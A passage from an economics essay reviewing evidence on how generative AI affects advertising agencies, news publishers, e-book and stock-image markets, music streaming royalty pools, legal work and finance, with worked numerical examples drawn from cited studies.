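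Omnicom's executives say they do not currently expect AI to shrink the workforce, according to *Omnicom Prepares Further Cuts as it Streamlines its Business Post-Merger* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026). The technology chief, Paolo Yuvienco, gives the example of testing many more advertisements on simulated audiences before a client pays for space. This fits the contest model, which predicts that the agency does more for the same money when nothing limits effort.

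John Wren, Omnicom's chief executive, is less sure who will keep the savings. He had expected clients to take them and spend them with Omnicom. He still expects this from some clients, but wants others to pay according to results, so that Omnicom shares in the money a good idea brings in. Agencies that charge by the hour have a particular problem, since AI reduces the hours worked.

Executives' statements about AI deserve some suspicion, because an agency that sells human creativity has little reason to tell clients that a machine now supplies it. AI may also reduce an agency's work indirectly, when a client makes its own advertisements with a platform's tools and stops hiring the agency. The agency would record this as lower client spending and cut staff because its revenue had fallen. WPP's figures give this idea mixed support. Revenue at its creative division fell by 4.9% as clients spent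 less, but revenue at its production division, where one might expect AI to reduce revenue first, rose by 1.6%.

Rivalry between agencies also matters. WPP and Publicis have access to much the same AI, yet WPP is shrinking and Publicis is winning clients. In Campaign Asia's *Publicis grows 4.5% in Q1* (2026), the Publicis chief executive, Arthur Sadoun, accuses competitors of "massive layoffs". But even Publicis, with underlying growth of 4.8% in the second quarter, is growing more slowly than world advertising, so both agencies are losing share of a growing market.

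### AI answers and visits to publishers

News publishers depend on search engines to send them visitors, who see advertisements and may buy subscriptions. AI answers weaken this arrangement because someone who reads a summary above the search results may have no reason to open the article it is based on.

The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. The gap between 8% and 15% probably exaggerates the effect of the summaries, because they appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, found that its members' median traffic from Google search was 10% lower over eight weeks in May and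 June 2025 than a year earlier.

Google disputed Pew's method and said that the searches in the study were unrepresentative. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from search to websites were fairly stable from one year to the next, and that visitors who clicked were less likely to leave at once. Google did not publish the data. Its statement could be true even if Pew's figures are right. Suppose half of all searches produce a summary, and the click rate falls from 15% to 8% on those but stays at 15% on the rest. The average rate drops to 11.5%, and total clicks stay the same if people search about 30% more. Even if the total is stable, newspapers could lose clicks if more of them go to forums and video sites.

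Advertisers are following readers to AI search. WPP Media expects advertising there to grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to over $100 billion by 2030. According to The Media Leader, much of this growth is coming out of budgets for traditional search, so it is partly money moving from a platform's old product to its new one. The shift matters to publishers because traditional search sent them more visitors.

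Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their articles. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of about $10 billion. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20–25 million a year, just under 1% of the newspaper's revenue. If a journalist costs $125,000 a year to employ, the Amazon deal would pay for 160 to 200 of them. These sums are useful, but they went to well-known publishers with good lawyers, and a local paper has little leverage over an AI company.

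### Paying creators for training data

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that such payments can lead creators to lose their remaining customers, even though they seem to return some of the savings from automation to creators. The paper models a site, such as a stock-photo library, that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on the creators' work.

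The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers with varied tastes. A creator's picture never quite matches what most customers want. The AI matches each customer's taste exactly, but its quality depends on training on both creators' work. The site sets one price for human pictures and another for AI pictures. Creators receive a fixed share of the revenue from their own sales, and each has a cost of staying on the site. If a creator leaves, the site also loses the training data.

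When the site doesn't pay creators for their data, the weaker creator stays only if sales cover the cost of staying. The site therefore keeps the price of human pictures low enough that some customers still buy them. If the site has to share its AI revenue with creators, the weaker one will stay even without selling anything, so the site can raise the price of human pictures and push customers towards the AI.

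The table shows an example with 1,000 customers. It uses the values from Luo and colleagues' illustrations, with one unit of value set at $10. Creators receive 30% of revenue and split the AI part equally.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a human picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
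| Customers of the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Better creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |
| Site's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain over what they pay | $981 | $621 | $28 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same whether or not the site pays creators, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of human pictures. Both creators are much better off. Customers lose almost all their gain, because the site charges AI users exactly what a picture is worth to them. Total welfare still rises, because more customers get a picture that suits them. In this example the site earns more by not paying creators, so it would pay them only if the law required it. When creators have higher costs of staying, the site may pay them voluntarily, because keeping them through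 sales becomes too expensive.

The difference between paying creators a share of AI revenue and not paying them grows as the AI improves. Without payment, the site raises the AI price as quality improves, but the creators' sales don't change. With payment, the site also keeps raising the price of human pictures until nobody buys them, and the creators' only income is their share of AI revenue. This result holds if customers need moderate effort to get the picture they want from the AI, but if they need enough effort, the weaker creator regains some sales.

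The most important assumption is that the site needs to keep both creators. A real photo library has many contributors, and losing one hardly affects its AI. The site then has little reason to protect any individual's sales, so unpaid creators could lose their customers too. Once the AI has learned from a picture, it may also keep the benefit after the photographer leaves. Luo and colleagues have in mind cases where the licence expires or the site needs new pictures. Where neither applies, the threat to leave is weak.

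The value of each payment also depends on how many creators share the money. In the example, the creators' share of AI revenue is $1,526. That pays two creators well, but 100 would get about $15 each, less than the $52 it costs the weaker creator to stay. Paying every contributor equally also encourages people to upload cheaply made pictures just to collect a share, which dilutes the fund just as new titles dilute a revenue pool. Paying by quality would discourage this, but Luo and colleagues find that it may fail to keep displaced creators whose work adds little to the AI.

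Even generous payments would do little for employment. A photographer would receive them mainly for pictures that already exist, and so could earn more than before while having almost no new paid work.

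## What AI has done to books, images and music

The photo library in that example is imaginary, but people have been selling AI-made work in real markets since late 2022. Economists and computer scientists have studied two of these markets closely, Amazon's e-book shop and a large stock-image site. Music streaming services publish some figures on what people upload and play.

### Amazon's new books and their readers

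Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon for each of 30 categories in each month from 2020 to 2025. About 100,000 titles a month came out until mid-2022, and over 300,000 a month in late 2025. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022 and five times as many self-help books, but slightly fewer books on education and teaching.

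To find out whether people read the new books, Reimers and Waldfogel drew 160 titles at random from each category and month, over 330,000 in total, and weighted them to represent the ten million released. They had no sales figures for these books, so they used the number of customer ratings each had received by April 2026, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of the books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They counted each of these as an AI book unless Pangram classified its preview as fully human.

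The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022. It reached 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If releases triple and all the growth comes from AI, two-thirds of the new books should contain AI text, which is close to the share Pangram found for 2025.

Few people read AI books, which averaged 5.9 ratings each, compared with 81.9 for human-written books. This is partly because AI books are newer and more common in some categories than others, but even within the same category and month they attracted about 61% fewer ratings. Using AI explains only part of this remaining gap, because authors who had never sold well were the most likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ratings penalty for AI books was 35–40% as large as it was across authors. The penalty also shrank each year.

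Reimers and Waldfogel then used the nested logit model to estimate the gain in consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. These gains are small given that AI books made up more than half of the titles. The top 200 new books in a category each month were no better where releases had grown fastest, and the improvement was among lower-ranked books.

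The 7.2% rise in surplus also suggests that human-written books have about 5% fewer readers than they would have had without the AI books. When most people choose none of the new books, surplus in this model is roughly proportional to D^(1 − σ), where D is the total appeal of all the titles and each title's share of readers is its share of D. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, a value from their earlier research, so a 7.2% rise in surplus requires a 13% rise in D. AI books therefore have about 12% of the readers of 2025's new books. Total readership grows by only about 7%, so some of those readers would otherwise have read human-written books. With the other values of σ they try, 0.25 and 0.75, human-written books lose about 3% and 9% of their readers, respectively.

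The model implies this loss, but nobody has observed it directly. Reimers and Waldfogel did observe how many books established authors released. They collected every title from 2008 to 2025 in eight narrow genres, such as economics, sports biography and mysteries with women sleuths, and followed authors who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022, allowing for the usual change in output over a career. These authors' output was level until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024. Few of them seem to have used AI to increase their output, since it turned up in only about 10% of established authors' books, compared with over 40% of newcomers'.

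### What each novel earns

An author can keep publishing while earning less, so detecting a fall in income requires sales data. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained daily sales from one of the five biggest publishers, which tracks Amazon's e-book market. They studied self-published genre fiction (mostly romance, fantasy and crime) released between January 2023 and March 2026. To exclude titles that had hardly sold, they dropped any that never rose above rank 1.5 million, which left a final sample of 14,419 novels.

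They also got the full text of each novel by buying it, borrowing it from a library or asking the author. Running whole books through Pangram is more reliable than checking a preview, since an author may write the opening and generate the rest with AI. They called AI text "substantial" when Pangram flagged more than 25% of a book's passages.

| AI text in the novel | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
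| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These shares cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. Compared with novels containing no AI text, those with substantial AI text earned about half as much on average, and those with a little earned about 18% less. Some novels with AI text were still large successes. One with substantial AI text took in $643,000 in a year from about 80,000 copies. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with substantial AI text made up about 20% of the sample's sales, up from almost nothing in early 2023.

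From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles that sold in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. These are the study's most striking numbers, but they deserve little weight because the sample starts in January 2023. The first quarter contains only brand-new books, and later quarters contain more and more old ones.

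Suppose that in an unchanging market, 1,000 novels come out each quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. A researcher who starts with one quarter's books and adds new ones as they come out first sees 1,000 novels earning $1 million a quarter. Three years later the sample contains 13,000 novels earning $3.4 million a quarter, and quarterly revenue per title has dropped from $1,000 to $262, although every author is doing as well as before. The 8.9-fold rise is similarly weak evidence about the revenue pool for novels, because the sample leaves out everything published before 2023.

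Chakrabarty and colleagues' other comparison avoids this problem. It compares what books released in 2023 and books released in 2025 earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling title fell in six of the eight genres, but rose by 21% in the genre that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and by 4% in science fiction. Among novels with no AI text, revenue per title fell in seven of the eight genres and rose only in fantasy, by 35%, so poorly selling AI books lowering the average cannot be the only reason for the decline.

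This is decent evidence of dilution, but it is still only a correlation, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that fantasy, the one exception among the eight genres, is also the genre AI reached last and least, as one would expect if AI caused the falls elsewhere. But a single exception proves little, and fantasy may simply have been in fashion. Revenue per title also rose in 2024, for books with and without AI text, while the number of AI books was growing quickly. Anyone who attributes the falls to dilution has to explain why it didn't show until 2025.

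Some authors started using AI between 2023 and 2025, so the group of novels without AI text changed. Losing best-selling authors could have lowered the group's average without any dilution, but Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were more likely to adopt AI. Their departure should have raised the average of those who remained, so the change in the group probably hides part of the fall.

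Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that novels without substantial AI text held a smaller share of the 25 best-selling places in their genre when novels with it made up more of the catalogue. Their share was 63% at the highest exposure and 88% at the lowest. Some of this difference is automatic, since a group with more titles will usually have more of them near the top. The 25 places are also ranked within the sample, not across Amazon as a whole, which may be why AI books seem to have reached the top here but not in Reimers and Waldfogel's data.

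### More books and less money for each

One study finds no displacement of established authors and the other finds that human-written novels earn less. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. An author who used to publish two novels a year earning $10,000 each and now publishes three earning $7,000 each has increased output by 50% and income by 5%, but revenue per book has fallen by 30%. If each of the three novels earned $5,000 instead, output would still be up by 50%, but income would be down by 25%. In both cases, Reimers and Waldfogel would record more activity, and Chakrabarty and colleagues would record dilution.

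Their findings about demand are harder to reconcile. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, human-written books from 2025 attract about as many ratings as those from before 2022, which doesn't fit easily with a fall in revenue. Lower prices could explain this, since they reduce revenue without reducing readership. The mix of books could also explain it. The ratings cover every sort of e-book, and a new title may attract readers of genre fiction, who read many similar novels, more easily than readers of history. Reimers and Waldfogel also had to project a recent book's eventual number of ratings from two months of growth, so their estimates could be off.

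Neither study counts the people who make a living from writing. That would require adding up each author's income across books and pen names and subtracting Amazon's commission. Chakrabarty and colleagues can track names but not the people behind them. They cite The New York Times on one romance author who reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per novel. If one person can publish that much under 21 names, the number of titles is a very poor guide to the number of writers. Of the 385 names that kept releasing novels with substantial AI text after a first one, 287 published more per month than before.

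Dilution has also come up in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), which authors brought over the use of their books to train AI, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that flooding a market with substitutes could defeat an AI company's claim of fair use, but noted that the case included no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their study as such evidence. But comparing 2023 with 2025 can't show what authors would have earned in 2025 without AI, which is what a court would want to know.

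### A stock-image site before and after AI

The best causal evidence comes from images. Goldberg and Lam studied a site with almost half a billion pictures and videos, where buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images and artists get 33% of the net price of each image used. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images if artists labelled them, but for legal reasons it still banned AI-made images of real brands. Results for searches such as "tennis ball" therefore filled up with AI images, while results for Starbucks or Chanel did not.

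Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and compared 1,445 ordinary terms with 395 brand terms. Any other change on the site, such as in the number of subscribers, should have affected both groups, so they attribute the difference between the groups to AI. The table shows the effect from the seventh month after the announcement, when AI images had arrived.

| Monthly measure | All images | Images made without AI |
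| --- | --- | --- |
| New images | up 119% | down 20% |
| Artists contributing | up 89% | down 22% |
| New images sold | up 48% | down 32% |
| Chance that a new image sells | down 4.8 points | down 5.6 points |

(Goldberg and Lam's introduction gives 39% for the rise in sales, which is the raw coefficient from a regression in logarithms. It converts to 48%.)

Total sales grew because AI images gained more sales than other images lost. But the number of artists grew much more than sales did, so sales per artist fell by about a fifth. Roughly 24% of new images in ordinary markets sold before the change, so a drop of about five points is large. Revenue may also have grown less than sales, because subscribers pay nothing extra when they use more of their monthly allowance.

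The losses were worst in small niches, where AI took over production almost completely. They were somewhat milder for pictures of people, which the site accepts only with a signed release from anyone recognisable. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gave photographers who work with human models a way to set themselves apart.

The comparison between ordinary and brand markets has two weaknesses. First, artists who stopped making images of tennis balls may have started photographing Starbucks cups, which would add images to the brand markets and exaggerate the loss in the ordinary ones. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to brand markets whose images were least like those in ordinary markets. Second, production without AI had already fallen by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before AI images were allowed. Artists may have expected the competition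 and left early, or something else may already have been causing the two groups of markets to diverge.

It's also unclear how many of the missing artists stopped working, because someone who switched entirely to AI would disappear from the right-hand column while still selling images. Reimers and Waldfogel count an established author's books whether or not they contain AI-generated material. That explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results, since Reimers and Waldfogel also find that the number of human-written books stayed about level.

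A better explanation is that AI images were good and AI books were not. Using a model trained on past image sales, Goldberg and Lam estimate that new images became slightly more appealing after AI arrived. A journalist needs only one suitable picture of a petrol pump and doesn't care who made it, while readers look for authors they already know. As the entry model implies, cheap new work does the most damage when it is about as appealing as the work it competes with. AI books are catching up, so the book market may become more like the stock image market.

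### Shared royalty pools

Buying a novel brings new money into the market, but playing a song on a streaming service usually doesn't, because the listener has already paid for the month. Most services set aside part of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it according to each track's share of all streams.

Suppose a service has $40 million to share among 10 billion streams. Each stream earns 0.4 cents, so a musician with a million streams gets $4,000. If people upload 100,000 AI tracks and nobody plays them, the musician still gets $4,000. If the AI tracks add 200 million streams, the same $40 million is divided among 10.2 billion streams, and the musician gets $3,922. The people who uploaded the AI tracks get about $784,000, all of which comes out of everyone else's income.

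This happens even if the 200 million streams are extra listening that displaced no other song. In a shop, extra sales would expand the market and take no money from other sellers. A shared pool grows only through new subscribers, higher fees or more advertising, so extra listening by existing subscribers reduces the payment for each stream. A fraudster can also collect a share of the pool without any human listeners, by uploading thousands of AI tracks and having software play each one a few hundred times, which avoids drawing attention to any single track.

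Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription for e-books, works the same way. Readers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many books as they like, and Amazon divides a monthly fund among authors by the number of pages read. If the fund is $50 million and subscribers read 10 billion pages, an author gets $1.50 when someone finishes a 300-page novel. If subscribers also read a billion pages of AI novels and Amazon keeps the fund at $50 million, the author gets $1.36. Amazon sets the size of the fund, so it can prevent this drop by adding money.

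Chakrabarty and colleagues find that the lead in revenue share that human-written novels have over novels with substantial AI text is 8.4 percentage points smaller in genres where more books are in Kindle Unlimited, after allowing for how common AI text is. This probably has more to do with readers than with the fund. A subscriber risks only time by trying an unknown author, while someone who pays $5 for a novel has a reason to stick with a familiar name. The sales data don't separate borrowing from buying, so they can't show how much the payment per page fell.

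### AI tracks on streaming services

In music, AI accounts for a much larger share of uploads than of listening. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, according to Wendel (2026) in a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days these tracks make up more than half of everything delivered to Deezer, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. They first exceeded half of deliveries this summer, as Belfiore (2026) reported in July in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

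Most of those streams are fake. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is between 0.15% and 0.45% of the total. Apple Music's figures are consistent with this estimate. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reported in August that fully AI-made music makes up more than a third of the service's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of its listening.

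Higher figures usually come from a broader definition. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) refers to music released in July that used AI, a wider category than fully AI-made music. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026), Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that partly AI-made tracks are harder to detect. The listening figures leave these tracks out, so they understate how much of the music people hear involved AI.

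Many people have come across AI music without noticing. Deezer checked the libraries of over 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 74% of streaming users thought they had none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). One track among thousands was enough to count, so AI music could still be a tiny share of listening. But the result does suggest that AI songs aren't failing because people dislike the sound. In an earlier Deezer test, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a real one.

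A more likely reason is that listeners never come across most of them. Deezer keeps fully AI-made tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts, where listeners would find an unknown artist. Deezer's 1–3% share therefore partly reflects this policy, and a service that promoted AI music might see a much larger share. Barmack (2026) writes in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that the platforms are betting that the low share may not last.

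For now the direct loss to musicians is small. Even if every fraudulent stream at Deezer earned royalties, AI tracks would receive at most 3% of the pool. But CISAC, an international body that represents songwriters and other creators, forecasts that AI will put nearly 25% of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. AI tracks would need about a quarter of all streams to have that effect through streaming alone. Musicians who write background music for videos and advertisements are probably in more danger, because their customers resemble buyers of stock images. Streaming figures don't cover this work.

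### Upload limits and royalty rules

In September 2023, Amazon limited authors to self-publishing three books a day. Releases kept rising, and rose fastest in 2025. The limit was too high to affect most authors. It allows over 1,000 books a year, and even the romance author with 21 pen names published fewer than one a day. About 3,300 accounts publishing three books a day could produce all 300,000 monthly releases. The limit may have stopped a few people from uploading thousands of titles, and nobody knows how many books would have been released without it. But it can't prevent growth that comes from many authors each publishing a little more.

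Amazon also requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it does not tell buyers. None of the 14,419 novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample disclosed whether it contained any. Readers have to rely on reviews, which help somewhat because AI books have slightly lower star ratings. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, read 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The most accused book had an average rating of 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews made this accusation.

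The stock-image site's ban on AI in brand pictures appears to have worked, helped by advantages that Amazon lacks. Both people and software check every image before it goes on sale, and artists caught hiding their use of AI lose their account and every image in it.

Deezer has targeted royalties rather than the number of uploads. It pays none on streams it identifies as fraudulent, whoever made the track. Since July it has also been deleting fully AI-made tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian report. Deleting the unplayed tracks tidies the catalogue but leaves no more money for other musicians, because those tracks weren't earning any. Apple's new rule requires record companies and distributors to declare when AI made a material part of a track, and listeners will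 see a "Made With AI" mark.

Deezer began keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations in 2025, but daily deliveries have kept rising. When a track costs almost nothing to make, even a very small chance of income justifies uploading it, and the same files can go to other services with weaker rules. Deezer's policy has done better at protecting the royalty pool than at discouraging uploads, assuming that its software catches most of the fraud, though the company can't count the fake streams it misses.

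Deezer has not yet decided whether to stop paying for AI tracks that real people choose to play. AI tracks account for under 0.5% of listening, so the decision would hardly change what a musician earns today. If their share reached 20%, the share of sales that AI-heavy novels now have in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the decision would determine who gets a fifth of the royalty pool.

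## AI in law, finance, hiring, schooling and science

Lawsuits, job openings and grant rounds divide their prizes even more unequally than streaming services divide their royalty pools. In Tullock's contest model, rivals who all get the same AI tool put in more effort for the same prize but spend as much as before. Jobs then depend on how much of that spending still goes to people. Researchers can test this in law, finance, hiring, schooling and science, though they have measured effort in these fields much better than employment.

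### Lawsuits

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that AI can make legal tasks cheaper without making it cheaper to win a case. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a favourable settlement. The result of a lawsuit often depends on which side does better work. If AI lets both sides do twice as much work, each may need to do that much just to keep its old chance of winning.

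Their historical evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the two sides exchange relevant documents. Discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of cases that use it. Once companies kept their records on computers, lawyers could search them much faster. But there were also far more records, and each side could burden the other by demanding too many documents or by hiding the useful ones among thousands of others. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for each page that appeared at trial. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

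That is a rise of 74%, or about 40% after inflation. The figure is per company, so it could reflect more lawsuits as well as more expensive ones. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too weak to attribute the rise to digitisation. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that faster searching reliably makes lawsuits cheaper.

Tullock's model also leaves out that a side can gain in discovery by raising its opponent's costs, because the party facing higher costs will usually settle on worse terms. Suppose a company would have to spend $200,000 searching its records to defeat a worthless claim. It does better to settle for any smaller amount. If AI cuts the cost of the search to $20,000, the company has reason to settle only for less than $20,000, unless the other side can request ten times as many documents. Federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the needs of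 the case, but a judge may find a larger request proportionate once each document costs less to review.

This may help to explain why litigants spend so much. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which each side typically spent $500,000 on a patent case worth under $1 million, so the two sides' costs together exceeded the value of the case. Two equal rivals in Tullock's model would together spend only half of what is at stake. (The parties may also have had more at stake than the case itself, for instance if other firms were waiting to see whether the patent would hold.)

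Debt collection is a contest in which only the collectors have benefited from technology. They can now buy old debts and file suits cheaply, and the number of suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, although many of the claims are weak and responding is not complicated. This roughly matches the model's prediction that when one side's costs are far lower, the other side hardly competes and the stronger side doesn't need to spend much to win.

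AI could help these defendants answer, but rules against practising law without a licence are an obstacle. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted volunteers to help people fill in New York's response form, which includes legal terms such as "laches". A federal judge protected the scheme from these rules, but an appeals court later removed that protection. It is unclear whether the rules apply to AI systems. If they didn't, both sides would have reason to spend more on these cases. In a contest model, that spending is extra effort for the same prize, but courts would also hear defences that they now never hear.

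Curl and colleagues expect judges to become a bottleneck. They cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel calculates that even moving all US spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

The bottleneck affects jobs by limiting how much effort the two sides can usefully make. If a court accepts only 30 pages of argument and hears a limited number of cases a year, lawyers cannot put all their new productivity into longer briefs and more suits. They can still put it into better arguments, but beyond some point cheaper work would reduce what clients spend. Curl and colleagues want to preserve these human limits and restrain the arms race between the two sides, but doing so could reduce lawyers' work, which the arms race protects.

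### Legal advice and unmet demand

Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, predicts that AI will increase the total amount of legal work. Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, and Chang expects many of these people to seek help once it costs less. Chang also expects clients who already have lawyers to ask for more thorough work, and lawyers to take on new tasks, such as checking what the AI has written.

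Much of this demand does not involve a contest. A person who makes a will does not need a better one than the neighbours have, and Curl and colleagues also exempt estate planning from their argument. Cheaper advice of this kind can benefit a client without harming anyone else. Whether it leads to more jobs for lawyers depends, as in other markets, on the elasticity of demand.

Chang's own figures show that that condition is hard to meet. He cites an estimate that 77% of potential demand for legal services goes unserved, so serving all of it would give lawyers a little over four times as much work as now. He also considers a fall in fees from $250 an hour to $25. If the cost of each matter fell that far, total revenue would drop by 57% even if lawyers served every potential client. Revenue would grow only if prices stayed above about a quarter of their present level, and in practice well above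 it, since not every potential client would hire a lawyer.

Chang concedes that a poor family may be unable to pay even $25 an hour, and expects legal aid organisations to meet much of the new demand. If AI cuts the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80%, a clinic can defend five tenants for what it now spends on one. Tenants would gain a lot, but a clinic with a fixed budget would still employ the same number of lawyers. The organisations that the federal Legal Services Corporation funds turn away 49% of nearly two million requests a year, so they could accept every request without hiring anyone if each lawyer handled twice as many cases. Chang treats growth in cases as growth in demand for lawyers, but demand for lawyers would grow only if new money came from larger legal aid budgets or from people who can pay.

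AI could lower fees at small law firms without reducing what lawyers earn. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by the legal software company Clio in which lawyers charged an average of $260 an hour but got paid for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. They spent most of the rest finding clients, sending bills and doing other administration. If AI took over enough of this work for a lawyer to collect payment for 3.2 hours, the lawyer could halve the fee and earn the same. The number of lawyers would not fall if clients bought at least twice as many hours at half the price, which requires a price elasticity of demand of at least about 1.

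Contracts fall between advice and litigation. Both parties to a merger gain from a clear agreement, but each side's lawyers also try to outwit the other's to get better terms. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. Some of the growth probably dealt with new legal risks. Some scholars think German contracts achieve much the same in fewer words, which suggests that some of the growth came from an arms race between lawyers.

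Chang gives similar examples. Lawyers did more thorough research after the Lexis database arrived in 1973, and wrote longer documents once they had word processors. Electronic discovery created a new legal specialty and an industry worth billions of dollars. Chang cites this history as evidence that technology creates legal work, and Curl and colleagues cite part of it as evidence that technology doesn't save clients money. Both can be right, because clients pay lawyers for the extra work.

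His comparison with bank tellers is less helpful. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Together, these figures imply 7% fewer tellers. Chang reports that total teller employment still grew, but cheaper branches alone would not explain that growth.

The figures Chang cites show no decline in legal employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 864,800 lawyers in the United States in 2024 and projects 4% growth by 2034, or about 35,000 more lawyers. Of 2024 law school graduates, 93.4% had jobs within ten months, the highest share on record. Chang argues that if AI threatened lawyers' jobs, these figures would already show a decline.

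That conclusion is premature. In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, only 30% of lawyers used AI, up from 11% a year earlier, and large firms often choose their recruits long before graduation. The count also covers only lawyers. It leaves out the paralegals and contract reviewers whose searching is easiest to automate, and Turner made an exception for them when he claimed that zero-sum work is safe. Clients may not have received much of the saving yet either. In a Bloomberg Law survey that Chang cites, 39% of firms had predicted a move away from hourly billing, but only 9% saw one.

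### Finance

Finance has a much longer record of using new information technology. Philippon (2015), *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, examines what Americans paid for financial services over 130 years. It divides the income of banks, funds, insurers and other financial firms by the value of the assets they handled, such as company shares, loans and deposits. This ratio, the unit cost of intermediation, was 1.5–2% a year, or up to $2 for every $100 of assets, both when clerks kept the books by hand and after the industry had spent decades buying computers.

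One possible reason is that financial firms used the computers against each other. Philippon wrote in an earlier draft, *The Size of the U.S. Finance Industry* (2011), that improvements in information technology "seem to have been cancelled by increases in trading activities". Suppose two funds race to trade on the same news, and the prize for the faster one is $1 million in trading profit, made at the expense of slower traders. If both buy faster computers, each still wins half the time, and the news reaches prices a fraction of a second sooner. Investors ultimately pay for the race.

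A stable unit cost is weak evidence for this on its own. Banks with few rivals could have kept the savings as profit, or banks could have started lending to smaller or riskier borrowers, who take more work per dollar. Philippon adjusted his estimate for such changes in the firms and households that finance serves.

The cost of financial intermediation was also less steady than a single range suggests. Nicolas Crouzet, an economist at Northwestern University, points out in *Discussion of "On the Cost of Financial Intermediation"* that it rose from 1970 to the late 1990s and then levelled off. Banks and brokers bought many computers in those decades. The basic contest model predicts that spending stays the same when effort becomes cheaper, so under that model a rise requires a larger prize or more rivals.

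The economist John Cochrane objects that prices for particular services did fall. According to *Cochrane (2013): Finance*, a summary of his argument, the average fee for actively managed share funds fell from 2.19% of assets in 1980 to 1% in 2007, and the average fee for bond funds fell from 2.04% to 0.75%. The funds' revenue rose because their assets grew faster than their fee rates fell.

Both findings can be true if investors moved towards more expensive services. Suppose they once kept all their money in funds that charged 2%, then moved 80% of it to funds that charge 1% and 20% to hedge funds that charge 6%. The average cost is still 2%, although ordinary funds cost half as much as before. The shift to hedge funds looks like a contest, because investors choose them largely in the hope of beating the market, and they cannot all beat it. Ordinary funds look more like cloth or steel, where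 better technology and competition brought prices down.

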